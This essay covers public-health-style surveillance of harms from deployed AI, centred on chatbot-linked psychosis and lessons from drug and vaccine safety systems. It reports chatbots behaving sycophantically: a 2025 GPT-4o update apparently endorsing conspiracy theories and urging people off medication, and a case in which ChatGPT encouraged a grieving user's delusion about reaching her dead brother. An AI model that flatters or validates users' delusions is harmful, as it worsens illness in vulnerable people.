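# Surveillance systems for emerging harms from deployed AI

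## Why some harms from AI escape every single observer

In public health, surveillance means continuously collecting and analysing data about a harm so that somebody can act to reduce it. It does not involve watching individuals. *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks*, by Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues, gives a similar definition. Health authorities run surveillance systems for infectious diseases and for the side effects of drugs and vaccines, but AI products have no settled equivalent. When a chatbot, a self-driving car or a lending algorithm hurts somebody, the evidence may end up in a doctor's notes, a news story, a Reddit thread, a court filing or the company's own logs, and often nobody is responsible for combining these sources. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026)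 proposed public systems that would collect people's reports about an AI product, analyse them together and act on the results. They knew of none in mainstream use.

Chatbot-linked psychosis, meaning delusions or other psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen during chatbot use, has left traces in nearly all of these places. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. The US National Institute of Mental Health's guide *Understanding Psychosis* lists its typical symptoms as delusions (false beliefs, such as that people on television are sending one special messages) and hallucinations, such as hearing voices that nobody else hears. The popular name is "AI psychosis", but Karthik Sarma, the psychiatrist interviewed in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, prefers "AI-associated psychosis" because the shorter name implies that AI directly causes the illness, which may not be true.

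Chatbots are suspected of contributing to delusions by agreeing with users too much. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that people in a first episode of psychosis often typed their delusional ideas into search engines, and that a chatbot can now take the search engine's place. A search engine returns a list of pages, whereas a chatbot replies to the individual user and may tell them they are right, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, suggest that sycophancy combines with the chatbot's false statements and the user's own vulnerability and habits of use to feed delusional thinking, though they call this mechanism provisional.

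### One case per clinic, hundreds in total

Take an invented harm that affects 1 in 1,000 new psychiatric patients, and a psychiatrist who sees 300 new patients a year. She should expect 0.3 cases a year, or one every three years and four months. If cases turn up independently of each other, the chance that she sees exactly $k$ of them in a year is

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-0.3}\,0.3^{k}}{k!}$$

which comes to 74% for no cases, 22% for one, and just under 4% for two or more.

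A thousand such psychiatrists would together see 300,000 new patients and about 300 cases. About 741 of them would see no cases, 222 would see one, and 37 would see two or more. Those 37 are the most likely to become suspicious, but each would greatly overestimate how common the problem is, since two cases in 300 patients is almost seven times the true rate.

Pooling is also less affected by missed cases than individual experience is. If the psychiatrists recognise only half the cases they see, the chance that a given psychiatrist recognises two in a year falls from about 4% to 1%, but the pooled file still holds 150 cases.

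Real cases cluster more than this. A clinic that treats many young people in a first episode will see more than its share, and its staff may spot something early. That seems to have happened at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that clinicians there saw a rise in patients with AI-related delusions and then turned to the medical records. But a surveillance system that relies on this kind of detection depends on the right patients happening to reach the right clinic.

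### Why a clinician can miss the case in front of her

The arithmetic depended on a psychiatrist having a fair chance of recognising a case she meets. She may not recognise harm from a chatbot, partly because it looks like an illness she already knows. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* notes that people with psychosis have incorporated the technology of their day into their delusions for over a century. A patient who talks about messages from a machine therefore fits an old pattern. Other causes can also be present. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. A chatbot had apparently backed up his delusions and contradicted medical advice. He was diagnosed with a substance-induced manic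 episode, so a count of diagnoses would attribute his case to substances. Excerpts from his chats were needed to show what the chatbot had contributed.

Chat excerpts are hard to obtain because the conversations are private. A family may see the user's behaviour without ever seeing the chat. The company holds the text, but its researchers may not read it either. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and outside academics, used automated classifiers to sort about a million messages, and nobody on the team saw their contents.

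An observer who reads only one exchange might not see the harm. Sarma told UCSF Magazine about a colleague's patient who worries about her health. She describes an ache to ChatGPT, which sensibly replies that it sounds normal and that she should see a doctor if something more serious develops. Then she asks again, up to 20 times a day. Each answer is fine on its own, so a check that looks at replies one at a time would pass them all, but the repetition may be making her anxiety worse.

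The product also changes while people are using it. In the third week of April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, "quietly", as Dai and colleagues put it. Users soon complained that the chatbot was endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication, and by April 29 the company had reversed the change. This fault was easy to detect because it seemed to affect everybody at once and produced screenshots that people wanted to share. Reddit threads from about the same time described severe "spiritual delusions", but many of those cases had been building for weeks, so the update could not fully explain them.

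Smaller changes are routine. Chatterji and colleagues mention occasional updates to the model and to its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every query. A pill's formula stays the same from month to month, but a chatbot's behavior may not, so a psychiatrist who meets a patient in June has no easy way of knowing how the chatbot behaved in April.

### What counts as a case, and what to divide by

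Researchers need a case definition, a written rule for deciding which reports count, before they can pool cases. CDC, the US federal public health agency, says in its guidelines for evaluating surveillance systems that a case definition can combine symptoms, test results and circumstances, and can set levels of certainty such as confirmed, probable and suspected.

Researchers have not settled on a definition of chatbot-linked psychosis, and the proposed definitions cover different cases. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes the condition as new or worsening psychotic symptoms "in temporal association with AI use". This definition depends only on timing, so it will include coincidences. In the Vanderbilt record study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) required more.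 Two raters read each patient's notes and chose between neutral use (such as looking up recipes), chatbot use that worsened the psychosis, and delusions about AI with no documented chatbot use. This excludes patients who merely believe that an AI is following them. However, the raters had to judge from notes written by others whether the chatbot made the psychosis worse, which is most of the causal question. They disagreed on about one patient in seven, and a third clinician decided those cases.

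A count of cases means little without a measure of exposure, or contact with the product. According to Chatterji and colleagues, 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 each. But someone who asks for a recipe and someone who talks to the chatbot all night both count as one user. If long, intense use causes the harm, hours or messages are a better measure of exposure. The choice of measure also affects how trends are interpreted. Daily messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans grew from 451 million in June 2024 to 2,627 million a year later. If the risk per message had stayed the same, the number of cases would have risen almost sixfold in that year without the chatbot becoming more dangerous.

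The denominator, meaning the number of people or the amount of use among which the cases arose, is often uncertain. OpenAI says ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, but Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites a footnote in the company's 2025 study, which says that logged-in users are counted by account and logged-out visitors by browser cookie. One person with two accounts or several devices can therefore be counted more than once. Double counting inflates the denominator and makes a harm look rarer than it is, though it is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way.

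Cases and denominator also have to come from the same population, as the CDC guidelines require. The message sample in Chatterji and colleagues excludes self-declared minors, people who opted out of sharing their data for training, deleted conversations and banned accounts. Dividing a newspaper's count of cases, some of them teenagers, by a total from that sample would therefore not give a valid rate.

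Ascertainment is the share of real cases that a source records, and the process by which it comes to record them. In the earlier example of 300 invented cases, if psychiatrists ask about chatbots in one case out of five, they find 60. If they report one in ten of those, the surveillance system receives six reports, and ascertainment is 2%. If a newspaper story then leads psychiatrists to ask in three cases out of five, the six reports become 18, although the harm has not changed. This is called stimulated reporting. The CDC guidelines accept that a system that catches few cases can still follow a trend, provided the share it catches stays fairly constant. That share is unlikely to stay constant when a harm gets heavy news coverage.

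### Signal, rate and cause

These weaknesses matter more for some purposes than others. The least demanding purpose is to find a signal, a pattern that suggests a product may cause a harm and justifies a closer look. *What is a signal?*, from UMC, the Uppsala centre that works with the World Health Organization on drug safety, describes a signal as essentially a hypothesis, usually based on more than one report. A few detailed cases can be enough, even without a denominator. Estimating the rate of a harm requires a case definition, a denominator and some idea of ascertainment. Proving cause requires a comparison with what would have happened to the same people, or very similar people, without the product.

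Coincidence is a serious rival explanation for chatbot-linked psychosis. NIMH estimates that 15 to 100 people per 100,000 develop psychosis each year. At that rate, a billion chatbot users would include 150,000 to 1,000,000 new cases a year, or roughly 3,000 to 19,000 a week, even if chatbots had no effect. Many of those people would have talked to a chatbot in the days before they fell ill, and some would have told it about their delusions because the delusions were on their minds. Age increases the overlap, because psychosis often begins between the late teens and the mid-20s, and Chatterji and colleagues found that users under 26 sent nearly half of all the messages that adults sent.

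This estimate is rough, because nobody has measured the incidence of psychosis among the world's chatbot users, but it shows why case reports don't prove that chatbots cause psychosis and why a flat national rate wouldn't rule it out. If chatbots caused an extra 10,000 cases a year, that would add between 1% and 7% to the expected number. Estimates of the expected number differ by a factor of almost seven, so a harm of that size would not show up in the overall statistics.

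Heavy chatbot use may also be an early sign of illness rather than its cause. Sarma, in the UCSF Magazine interview, compares it to a patient with bipolar disorder taking a lot of showers when mania sets in, which is a sign of the mania and doesn't cause it. He also says the episode may have been coming anyway, and the chatbot made it worse or brought it forward. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* sets out four roles that AI might play: a catalyst that brings on new symptoms, an amplifier of existing symptoms, a co-author that develops a harmful story with the user, or the subject of the delusion. In the data, a catalyst would increase the number of people who become ill, whereas an amplifier might leave that number unchanged and show up only as earlier or longer hospital stays.

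*Characterizing the spiral*, a review of the proposed mechanisms, finds that no reported case has settled which of these happened. Bergson and colleagues say that their study design cannot establish causation. The evidence is a signal with a plausible mechanism, which can be reason enough to act when the remedy is easy to apply. OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update because of a pattern in users' complaints, although the complaints could not show how common the problem was.

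### Where the time goes

The lag is the time between a harm and the moment when somebody able to act learns of the pattern. Buehler and colleagues break the equivalent interval for disease outbreaks into milestones, from exposure to the start of an intervention, so that evaluators can compare systems over the same stretch. For harms from AI the chain looks like this:

1. The harm occurs.
2. Someone notices that something is wrong.
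3. Someone connects it to AI.
4. Someone records the connection, in a medical note, a complaint, an article or a lawsuit.
5. Someone pools the records.
6. Someone publishes the pattern or acts on it.

NIMH says that people commonly have psychotic symptoms for more than a year before they receive treatment, so a source that relies on clinicians may not record a case until a year after symptoms begin. Outbreak investigators can often use a laboratory test to link an illness to its cause, but no blood test shows chatbot use. Unless the clinician thinks to ask about it, the case is recorded as ordinary psychosis, and a later search of the records for "ChatGPT" will not find it.

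The later steps also add delays. The Vanderbilt team searched notes dated up to April 15, 2026, and published on October 7, almost six months later, which is quick for a medical journal. The harm a delay does depends on what happens in the meantime. In an example from the CDC guidelines, a typical case of Shigella, a gut infection, reached health officials 11 days after symptoms began, which was too late because the patient could already have infected others, and they could have infected more people. With a chatbot, the company can replace the model within those six months, and then the finding describes a product that people can no longer use.

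## How medicine detects side effects after a product is on sale

Drug regulators know that some products they approve will have dangers nobody has yet seen. A company usually tests a drug on a few thousand people before approval. Kulldorff and Silva, in *Sequential Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, explain that such trials can miss a harm because it is too rare to turn up among so few patients, or because it affects only people whom the trial left out, such as the frail. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a drug taken by ten million people would injure 10,000 of them.

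Medicine has spent about sixty years building systems to detect harms after a product goes on sale. Proposals for AI often borrow from these systems. For example, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended adverse event reporting for AI.

### Waiting for somebody to write in

Around 1960 thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, left thousands of children with malformed limbs. In December 1961 *The Lancet* printed a letter from William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, who had seen severe malformations in babies whose mothers had taken the drug. He asked whether other readers had seen the same. Writing to a journal was about the best way he had to pool his cases with anyone else's.

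Britain set up the Yellow Card scheme in 1964. Trust the Evidence's *The System for Reporting Adverse Drug Reactions should come with a Warning* describes the scheme's purpose as early warning of unexpected reactions. The World Health Organization started a programme in 1968 for sharing individual case reports between countries, according to CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a draft report from an international council of medical scientists. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) runs the programme's database, VigiBase.

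The United States has had separate databases for drugs (FAERS), vaccines (VAERS) and medical devices (MAUDE). All three use spontaneous reporting, which means they depend on clinicians, patients or manufacturers to report suspected harms. In 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates all three kinds of product, began merging the databases into one platform called AEMS. The FDA said it had been processing about 6 million reports a year across seven databases. AEMS has replaced FAERS and displays the VAERS data, and MAUDE was due to follow by the end of May 2026. AEMS publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly, so outsiders can see them up to three months sooner, but it does not shorten the time a doctor takes to suspect a drug and fill in a form.

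After a report arrives, the FDA codes the event with terms from a standard medical dictionary, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" fall under the same heading. Safety staff look for unusual patterns, remove duplicates and read the individual cases. If a pattern still looks worrying, the agency may add it to a public list, the FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*. An entry means the agency is looking into a possible risk and has not yet decided whether the drug is responsible. The review may end with no action, a new warning on the label, an order for a further study, restrictions on who can take the drug, or its removal from sale.

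### Comparing reports with other reports

Safety staff look for side effects by comparing a drug's reports with the reports about everything else, a method called disproportionality analysis. They use it because 6 million reports a year are too many to read, and because a database of reports doesn't contain the number of people who took each drug, which they would need to calculate rates.

Suppose a database holds 100,000 reports, of which 1,000 concern one drug:

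| | Reports naming the event | Reports naming other events | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 100 | 98,900 | 99,000 |
| Total | 120 | 99,880 | 100,000 |

The event appears in 2% of the drug's reports and in about 0.1% of the others. Dividing one by the other gives the proportional reporting ratio (PRR):

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{20/1{,}000}{100/99{,}000} \approx 19.8$$

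If the drug were unrelated to the event, about 1.2 of the drug's 1,000 reports should mention the event, but 20 do. A common rule of thumb is to flag a drug-event pair when there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the table departs from chance, is at least 4. This pair would easily meet all three criteria, with a chi-squared statistic of about 298.

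A ratio of 19.8 does not mean that the drug makes the event 20 times more likely. The ratio would be the same whether the 1,000 reports came from ten thousand patients or ten million. It also depends on why patients take the drug. Reports about an antipsychotic will often mention psychosis because the patients already had it.

The ratio changes little when doctors under-report everything equally. If they send in half as many reports about the drug, the count falls to 10 out of 500, which is still 2%. Uneven reporting is a bigger problem. Suppose a news story prompts 40 more reports of the event from people who took the drug. The drug now has 60 reports of the event out of 1,040, and the ratio jumps to about 57 although nobody else has been harmed. If the drug instead attracts 1,000 more reports of nausea, the ratio halves to 9.9, and the more serious event becomes harder to spot.

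For these reasons, safety staff respond to a high ratio by reading the 20 reports closely. They may find that half describe the same patient, or that 15 of the patients fell ill within days of the first dose and recovered when they stopped taking the drug.

### RotaShield: a warning after ten months

On August 31, 1998, the United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, the most common cause of severe gastroenteritis in infants and young children. According to CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants in trials before licensing developed intussusception, in which one segment of the bowel folds into another and blocks it, compared with one of 4,633 infants in the comparison group. The difference could easily be chance, but the package insert listed the condition and the government's vaccine advisers asked for surveillance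 after licensing, so officials knew to watch for it.

*Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* (Iskander, Haber and colleagues, 2004) recounts that VAERS received ten reports of intussusception after the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield between December 18, 1998, and June 2, 1999. In the previous eight years, it had received four such reports for other vaccines. By early July, the number of reports for RotaShield had reached 15.

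CDC then worked out how many cases to expect by coincidence. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses. Before the vaccine existed, hospitals in New York admitted 51 infants with intussusception for every 100,000 infant-years, meaning 100,000 infants followed for a year. The number of cases that should fall within a week of a dose by chance is therefore

$$1{,}500{,}000 \times \frac{1}{52} \times \frac{51}{100{,}000} \approx 14.7$$

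or 14 to 16 once the uncertainty in the New York figure is included. Among the infants vaccinated in the period this calculation covers, VAERS had 11 reports of illness within a week. The reported number was lower than coincidence alone would produce, and an official who compared only those two figures might have closed the file.

CDC did not, because it knew that VAERS receives reports of only some cases. If doctors were reporting half of them, 11 reports would mean 22 cases, well above 15. The timing was also suspicious. Twelve of the 15 infants fell ill within a week of a dose, and 13 after the first of three doses. Reporting habits could explain some of that clustering, since a parent is more likely to blame a vaccine given a few days ago than one given two months ago.

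Officials therefore turned to data that did not depend on anyone suspecting a side effect. Staff at Kaiser Permanente, a health-care organisation, searched hospital diagnoses and records of barium enemas in Northern California. They found 314 cases per 100,000 infant-years in the week after a dose, compared with 45 among infants who never had the vaccine. After adjustment for age the risk was 5.7 times higher, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 50 because there were only nine cases, three of them in vaccinated infants. The rate in Minnesota was similar, at 292 in the week after a dose.

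The three sources of evidence were weak but consistent, though they did not prove that the vaccine was to blame. Postponing vaccination would also do little harm, since the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country. On July 16, 1999, ten and a half months after licensing and about seven months after the first report, CDC therefore advised doctors to postpone the vaccine.

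A later, larger study compared 429 infants who had intussusception with 1,763 who did not and found the risk 37 times higher three to seven days after the first dose, according to Iskander and colleagues. Another, of 463,277 children in managed care organisations, found it 30 times higher. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* gives the absolute risk as one or two additional cases per 10,000 infants. At that rate, the vaccine would be expected to cause only one or two cases among the 10,054 infants vaccinated in the original trials, which explains why those trials were inconclusive.

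The US government's advisers withdrew their recommendation for the rotavirus vaccine on October 22, 1999, because of a side effect. CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* adds that the decision might not suit countries where rotavirus is more dangerous. The disease killed 20 to 40 children a year in the United States and, by the estimates of the time, about 600,000 worldwide, so the vaccine's benefits could outweigh the same side effect in some other countries.

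### Missing reports and additional reports

Iskander and colleagues estimate that VAERS missed about half of the RotaShield cases, which is an unusually small share for a reporting system. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers looked intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached an official reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not. The median was 85% for particular serious reactions to particular drugs.

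Estimating the number of real cases by scaling up the reports does not work well, because estimates of under-reporting vary so much between studies. In the middle half of the studies, under-reporting ranged from 82% to 98%, so a hundred reports could mean about 560 real cases or 5,000. The review is twenty years old, but García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, still call under-reporting a major limitation of voluntary systems. An earlier version of their review strongly linked under-reporting to health professionals' knowledge of reporting and attitudes towards it.

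Publicity can quickly change attitudes to reporting. VAERS had 15 reports of intussusception after RotaShield vaccination when CDC issued its warning in July 1999. By the end of the year, it had 112 reports of children who had fallen ill before mid-August. Hardly anyone was giving the vaccine after the warning, so most of the increase came from parents and doctors recognising or reporting cases that had already happened. A graph of reports by arrival date would make the problem appear to grow sharply just as the vaccine went out of use.

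This is stimulated reporting, and here it improved the data. Investigators confirmed 98 of the 112 cases, nearly all from medical records. This was possible because a blocked bowel shows up on an X-ray. When the complaint is low mood or strange thoughts, a later reviewer has much less evidence, so it is far harder to separate the cases that publicity uncovered from those that people merely attributed to the product.

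Governments can also encourage reports. *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026) describes a US health department plan, announced in October 2026, to pay doctors who report suspected vaccine side effects. The physician Jake Scott objects that the payments would reward doctors for attributions that nobody verifies, so recorded injuries would rise whether or not real ones did (*HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, an opinion piece from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota). He does not object to more complete reporting itself. But the payments will change how completely side effects are reported, so counts from before and after they start will not be directly comparable.

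The data also depends on how manufacturers report incidents. For decades the FDA let makers of medical devices file some incidents in quarterly spreadsheets instead of one at a time. It announced the end of that programme in 2019 but quietly continued the practice through exemptions, according to Kenner (2026) in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people*, an article on a study in *The BMJ*. In 57% of these summary reports, the company described an adverse event "without identified device or use problem", a code that gives safety officers little to act on. The same code appears 72,988 times in an FDA tally of device reports from April to August 2026. In another 11% of the summary reports, the company wrongly claimed to be reporting a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 others.

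### Searching records at set intervals

Active surveillance searches a defined population's health records at set intervals, so investigators know how many people in that population received the product and don't have to rely on a doctor suspecting a side effect. In the Vaccine Safety Datalink, the CDC works with health-care organisations that keep electronic records of both vaccinations and later diagnoses. The FDA's Sentinel system does similar work, mainly for drugs. Insurers and health systems keep their own data, run the FDA's queries on it and send back the totals.

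The benefit is greatest when someone checks the data continually. Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues developed such a system for the Datalink in *Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events*. At each check, analysts compare the number of cases so far, $n$, with the number they would expect if the product were harmless, $\mu$. They then calculate how much better a higher rate fits the data than the expected rate does.

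For rare, independent events the probability of seeing $n$ cases when the average is $\mu$ is $e^{-\mu}\mu^{n}/n!$. The average that fits the data best is $n$ itself. Dividing the probability under that average by the probability under $\mu$, and taking the logarithm, gives the log-likelihood ratio:

$$\text{LLR} = (\mu - n) + n\ln\frac{n}{\mu}$$

Analysts set it to zero when $n$ is no larger than $\mu$, since they are looking only for an excess. With 2 cases expected and 7 seen,

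$$(2 - 7) + 7\ln(3.5) \approx 3.8$$

Raising $e$ to that power gives about 43, so the observed count is about 43 times as probable if the true rate is 3.5 times the expected rate as it is if the product is harmless.

Whether 3.8 should trigger an alarm depends on how often analysts test the data. A conventional test has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about a harmless product. With 52 independent tests in a year, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 93%. In practice, the tests overlap because each week's total includes all the earlier weeks. The chance therefore rises more slowly, but it still climbs far above 5%.

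Analysts deal with this by raising the threshold so that the chance of a false alarm stays at 5% over the whole period. Kulldorff and Silva provide tables of the exact values. If a team checks continuously until the expected number of cases reaches ten, the threshold is about 3.5. Seven cases when two were expected would exceed it. Six would score 2.6 and fall short, although six would be enough for a team that had planned a single look at that point. Continuous checking therefore requires one more case here, but it gives the team a chance to stop much earlier if the harm is large.

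At the very start of surveillance, when analysts expect only 0.01 cases, a single case scores 3.6 and triggers an alert. Few people would want to suspend a vaccine over one patient, so Kulldorff and Silva also give thresholds for teams that require a minimum number of cases before an alert.

Active surveillance has limits too. The records must show who used the product and when, which they do for prescriptions and vaccinations. Somebody usually has to choose in advance which outcomes to watch. The population also has to be large, as Kaiser's three vaccinated cases of intussusception showed. In *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks*, Brown and colleagues (2007) tried sequential testing on past data from nine health plans, partly to find out what other problems would come from using insurance claims. According to *Methods for drug safety signal detection*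 (Coste, 2022), spontaneous reports were still the primary way of catching reactions that trials had missed.

### Rofecoxib: four years with a known signal

The FDA approved the painkiller rofecoxib, sold by Merck as Vioxx, in May 1999. About 5,000 patients had taken it in the studies that supported approval, with no increase in heart attacks or strokes. FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004) gives the dates of the events that followed. In June 2000 the agency received the results of VIGOR, a trial that compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen. Patients on rofecoxib had fewer stomach ulcers, as Merck had hoped, but more heart attacks. The FDA's advisers discussed the trial in February 2001, and the label first included the finding in April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug on September 30, 2004, after an estimated 80 million people had taken it.

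Spontaneous reporting is poor at finding a harm like this because heart attacks are common among people who take painkillers for arthritis. *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (Graham et al., 2005) reports 8,143 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in about 2.3 million person-years among Kaiser patients in California on painkillers of this general type. At that rate, a doctor with 100 such patients would see one such event roughly every two years and ten months. If all of them switched to a drug that raised the risk by 59%, the paper's estimate for rofecoxib compared with a similar drug, she would see one about every 21 months. She would not notice the difference, and she would have no particular reason to report any single case.

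VIGOR was a randomised trial, though, so the regulator and the company did not have to rely on doctors noticing the harm. They had a signal by June 2000, but it could mean either that rofecoxib harmed the heart or that naproxen, the comparison drug, protected it. The naproxen hypothesis was reasonable in 2000, but other evidence was building up against it. By the end of that year, the randomised trials together had recorded 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the risk on rofecoxib was 2.3 times that in the comparison groups. Graham and colleagues later found no sign that naproxen protects the heart. Their data ended in December 2001, so Kaiser's records already contained much of the evidence almost three years before rofecoxib was withdrawn.

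Sales of rofecoxib finally ended because of a Merck trial testing whether the drug prevented bowel polyps. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* reports that, among the trial's 2,600 patients, those on the drug had almost twice as many cardiovascular events as those on placebo. Merck stopped the trial and withdrew the drug without an order from the FDA.

People still disagree about how early the company should have acted. The medical news site MDedge reported on a 2009 analysis of 30 trials which suggested that the risk could have been detected years before the withdrawal. A Merck spokesman called its methods flawed, and everyone who wrote it was or had been a consultant for people suing the company. But the 2000 trial result is undisputed, and nobody had the job of adding each new trial to the earlier ones and acting when the total crossed a set threshold, which a faster reporting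 system would not have changed.

### Clots after the 2021 COVID-19 vaccines

A far rarer harm took only weeks to find in 2021. The COVID-19 vaccines from AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson used a modified adenovirus to carry genetic instructions into cells. The European Union authorised AstraZeneca's vaccine on January 29, and several countries suspended it in March after reports of blood clots.

On March 18 the European Medicines Agency said that blood clots overall were no more common among vaccinated people than in the wider population. If "any blood clot" had been the only case definition, the investigation might have ended there. But a few reports described clots in unusual places, such as the veins that drain the brain, in patients who also had low platelet levels. Platelets help blood to clot, so doctors would normally expect a patient with a shortage of them to bleed. On April 7 the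 agency listed the combination as a very rare side effect. Its reviewers had examined 86 reported cases, 18 of them fatal, among about 25 million people who had received the vaccine.

The United States authorised Johnson & Johnson's vaccine on February 27. On April 13, six and a half weeks later, CDC and the FDA recommended a pause because of six reports of the same condition among more than 6.8 million doses. All six patients were women aged 18 to 48. When the agencies lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning, they knew of 15 cases in about 8 million doses, roughly one in 530,000. The RotaShield injury was 50 to 100 times more common, but it took ten months to lead to a pause.

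The six cases were easier to notice because the combination hardly ever occurs otherwise, whereas even six thousand additional heart attacks might not stand out. The patients also fell ill within about two weeks of a dose whose date was on record, and in the spring of 2021 doctors everywhere were watching for side effects. The American pause was also immediately useful for treatment because it alerted doctors to the condition. Doctors often treat clots with heparin, which could make this condition worse, so they needed to know about it even if vaccination was going to resume.

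### Varenicline: a warning that a trial reversed

Varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, is the closest of the four cases to chatbot-linked psychosis, because the suspected harm was psychiatric. The FDA approved it in May 2006. After reports of depression, aggression and suicidal behaviour among people taking it, the agency announced in November 2007 that it was investigating. In July 2009 it ordered a boxed warning, the most prominent warning a US drug label can carry.

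The reports were plausible but hard to interpret. Smokers have higher rates of depression and suicide than non-smokers, and nicotine withdrawal can make people irritable and low. A smoker who became suicidal two weeks after starting the drug had usually also just stopped smoking. News coverage of a violent death in Dallas in September 2007 may have prompted some of the later reports.

More reports of the same kind could not have settled the question. The FDA required the manufacturers of varenicline and bupropion, another stop-smoking drug, to run a randomised trial called EAGLES. The investigators assigned 8,144 smokers to varenicline, bupropion, nicotine patches or placebo. About half of the smokers had a current or past psychiatric disorder. Everyone in the trial was trying to quit, so quitting would affect all four groups alike.

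*The Lancet* published the results in 2016. Among smokers without a psychiatric history, 1.3% of those on varenicline had one of the moderate or severe psychiatric reactions the investigators counted, compared with 2.4% on placebo. Among those with a psychiatric history, the figures were 6.5% and 4.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The FDA removed the boxed warning in December 2016, almost seven and a half years after imposing it.

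During those years the warning may have discouraged some smokers from using one of the more effective ways to quit, and smoking kills a large share of those who continue. The FDA still had a defensible case for warning patients in 2009, when it had alarming reports and no trial large enough to check them. EAGLES also did not rule out every risk. In the group with a psychiatric history, the confidence interval allowed for up to 3.6 more reactions per 100 patients on varenicline than on placebo, and a trial of 8,144 people is too small to provide much evidence about suicide itself.

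## Reports from clinicians

In August 2023, about nine months after ChatGPT's release, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in an editorial that chatbots could trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis. Nobody had documented a case at the time. According to *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025), he thought the conflict between a chatbot seeming alive and its user knowing it is a machine could trigger such delusions, especially if the chatbot confirmed the user's far-fetched ideas. His hypothetical examples of what clinicians might see included a user who believes a foreign intelligence agency is spying on him through the chatbot, and one who believes he has worked out a planet-saving climate plan with ChatGPT.

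Østergaard (2025), in *Chatbots and delusions*, concedes that the concern was speculation when he first raised it. Speculation can still be useful for surveillance. Officials had only a hint that RotaShield might cause intussusception when they licensed it, but they arranged for someone to watch for cases. Østergaard lacked that authority and could only urge clinicians to learn enough about chatbots to recognise the symptoms. More than two years passed before psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) published what was probably the first clinical description of a case in a peer-reviewed journal, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

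In the meantime, Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* reports, chatbot users and especially their relatives wrote to Østergaard about delusions. Monthly views of his editorial rose from about 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025. The press was covering the subject by then, and OpenAI had recently withdrawn its overly agreeable GPT-4o update, so it is hard to tell how much of the new interest came from new cases.

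Because letters from strangers are difficult to check, Østergaard asked mental health professionals to write up patients they had personally examined. He also called for interviews with patients and for experiments. He told the university that he was "quite certain" of a causal relationship, but that his opinion was "quite uninteresting" until somebody tested it.

### The UCSF case

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman, "Ms. A", who worked in medicine and had never had psychosis or mania. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), for which she took an antidepressant and the stimulant methylphenidate. After losing a lot of sleep while on call, she started using GPT-4o. She asked it everyday questions, but she also wanted to know whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier,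 had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. She spent another sleepless night pressing the chatbot for information. Hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother.

The psychiatrists read Ms. A's chat logs. She first raised the idea of a digital version of her brother and encouraged ChatGPT to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT at first warned her that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. It then listed traces he had left online, told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and eventually assured her that she was not crazy. Pierre and colleagues conclude that the chatbot helped her delusions form, rather than merely being what they were about, as a television might be. Her discharge diagnosis was "unspecified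 psychosis", with bipolar disorder still to be ruled out.

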